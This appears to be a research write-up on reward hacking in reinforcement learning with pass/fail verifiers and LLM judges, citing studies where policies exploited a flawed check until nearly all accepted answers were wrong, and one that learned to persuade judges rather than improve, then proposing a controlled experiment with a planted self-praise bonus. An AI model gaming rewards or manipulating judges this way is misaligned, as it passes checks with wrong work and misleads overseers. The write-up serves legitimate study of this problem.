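Even a hard ceiling on the reward doesn't undo what the policy learned before reaching it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained policies with GRPO on a pass/fail check that accepted some wrong answers. The policies had already learned some of these wrong answers from examples, and at the start 56.2% of accepted answers were wrong. Over 20 rounds, the share of answers accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs.

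With an acceptance rate of 99.4%, at least 95% of groups of eight would be uniform, leaving almost no pressure to exploit the check or to return to correct answers. The ceiling stopped the exploitation from growing only after nearly all the damage was done. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the reward can't correct this. Every policy whose answers always pass earns the same maximum, so the reward doesn't favour a policy that answers correctly over one that exploits the check.

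Other parts of the reward can also determine which answers are favoured when the judge's scores tie, as the constant-judge lemma showed for TraceLift. *Physics-R1* (2026) describes a similar effect at the bottom of the scale. When every answer to a physics problem was wrong, a reward with partial credit still favoured those with the right formatting, while a pass/fail reward gave them all zero.

Exploitation doesn't require a ceiling either. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced ratings with comparisons between answers in the same group. The average win rate within a group is always one half, so this reward can't saturate across a whole group. The policy trained with a non-reasoning judge still exploited it severely. With a reasoning judge, the policy again learned to persuade judges rather than write better answers, and won 90.8% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2.

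### An experiment that varies only the scale

None of these studies isolates the effect of saturation. Chen and colleagues changed the checking method along with the scale, and CHERRL varied the bias but not the ceiling. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer. It trained models to draw boxes around objects in photographs, and rewarded them either in proportion to the overlap with the correct box or only for reaching a threshold of 50% or 75% overlap.

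All versions did about equally well on the easiest test, which required 50% overlap. The pass/fail versions fell behind on tests stricter than their own pass mark, and sampling more answers did not help. The reward measured true overlap, so there was nothing to exploit, and the result shows how a ceiling hurts performance even without exploitation. However, the version with the continuous reward also used a different training method.

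A direct test would train the same policy in three runs, with one judge that rates every answer from 0 to 100. One run would use the full score as the reward, one would cap the score at 80, and one would use a pass mark of 80. The software should compute all three rewards from the judge's 0-to-100 scores, because changing the scale in the judge's instructions could change its ratings.

| Judge's score | Full score | Ceiling at 80 | Pass mark of 80 |
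|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 80 | 1 |
| 85 | 85 | 80 | 1 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

With per-group scaling, the last two rewards give this group identical advantages. The experiment should therefore include runs with and without scaling. It should also omit length penalties and other reward terms at first, then add them in separate runs to see whether they dominate.

As in CHERRL, the judge's score would include a small bonus for a known, useless feature, such as self-praise. The software must add this bonus before applying the ceiling, so that an answer already at 80 gains nothing. The researchers could then count how often the feature appears, without guessing which changes are exploits.

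People would compare a sample of new answers with a fixed set of earlier ones every 20 steps, without seeing the scores or knowing which run produced the answers. Models from other families could rate a larger sample if they had not been used to train the judge and did not use its rubric. Each version would have several runs, and training would continue for several hundred steps after the capped reward levelled off.

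If saturation invites exploitation, the useless feature should spread faster under the ceiling than with the full score before most groups are uniform. If saturation limits exploitation, the feature should stop spreading under the ceiling once most groups are uniform but keep spreading with the full score. A fall in human ratings during the plateau would show that the reward was hiding a decline.

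A capped run might look safer only because it learned less. The researchers should therefore compare runs at the same KL divergence from the starting policy as well as at the same step. They could also remove the planted bonus from some capped runs after the plateau while keeping the ceiling. If the feature that earned the bonus remained common, the ceiling would have preserved an exploit that the judge no longer rewarded.
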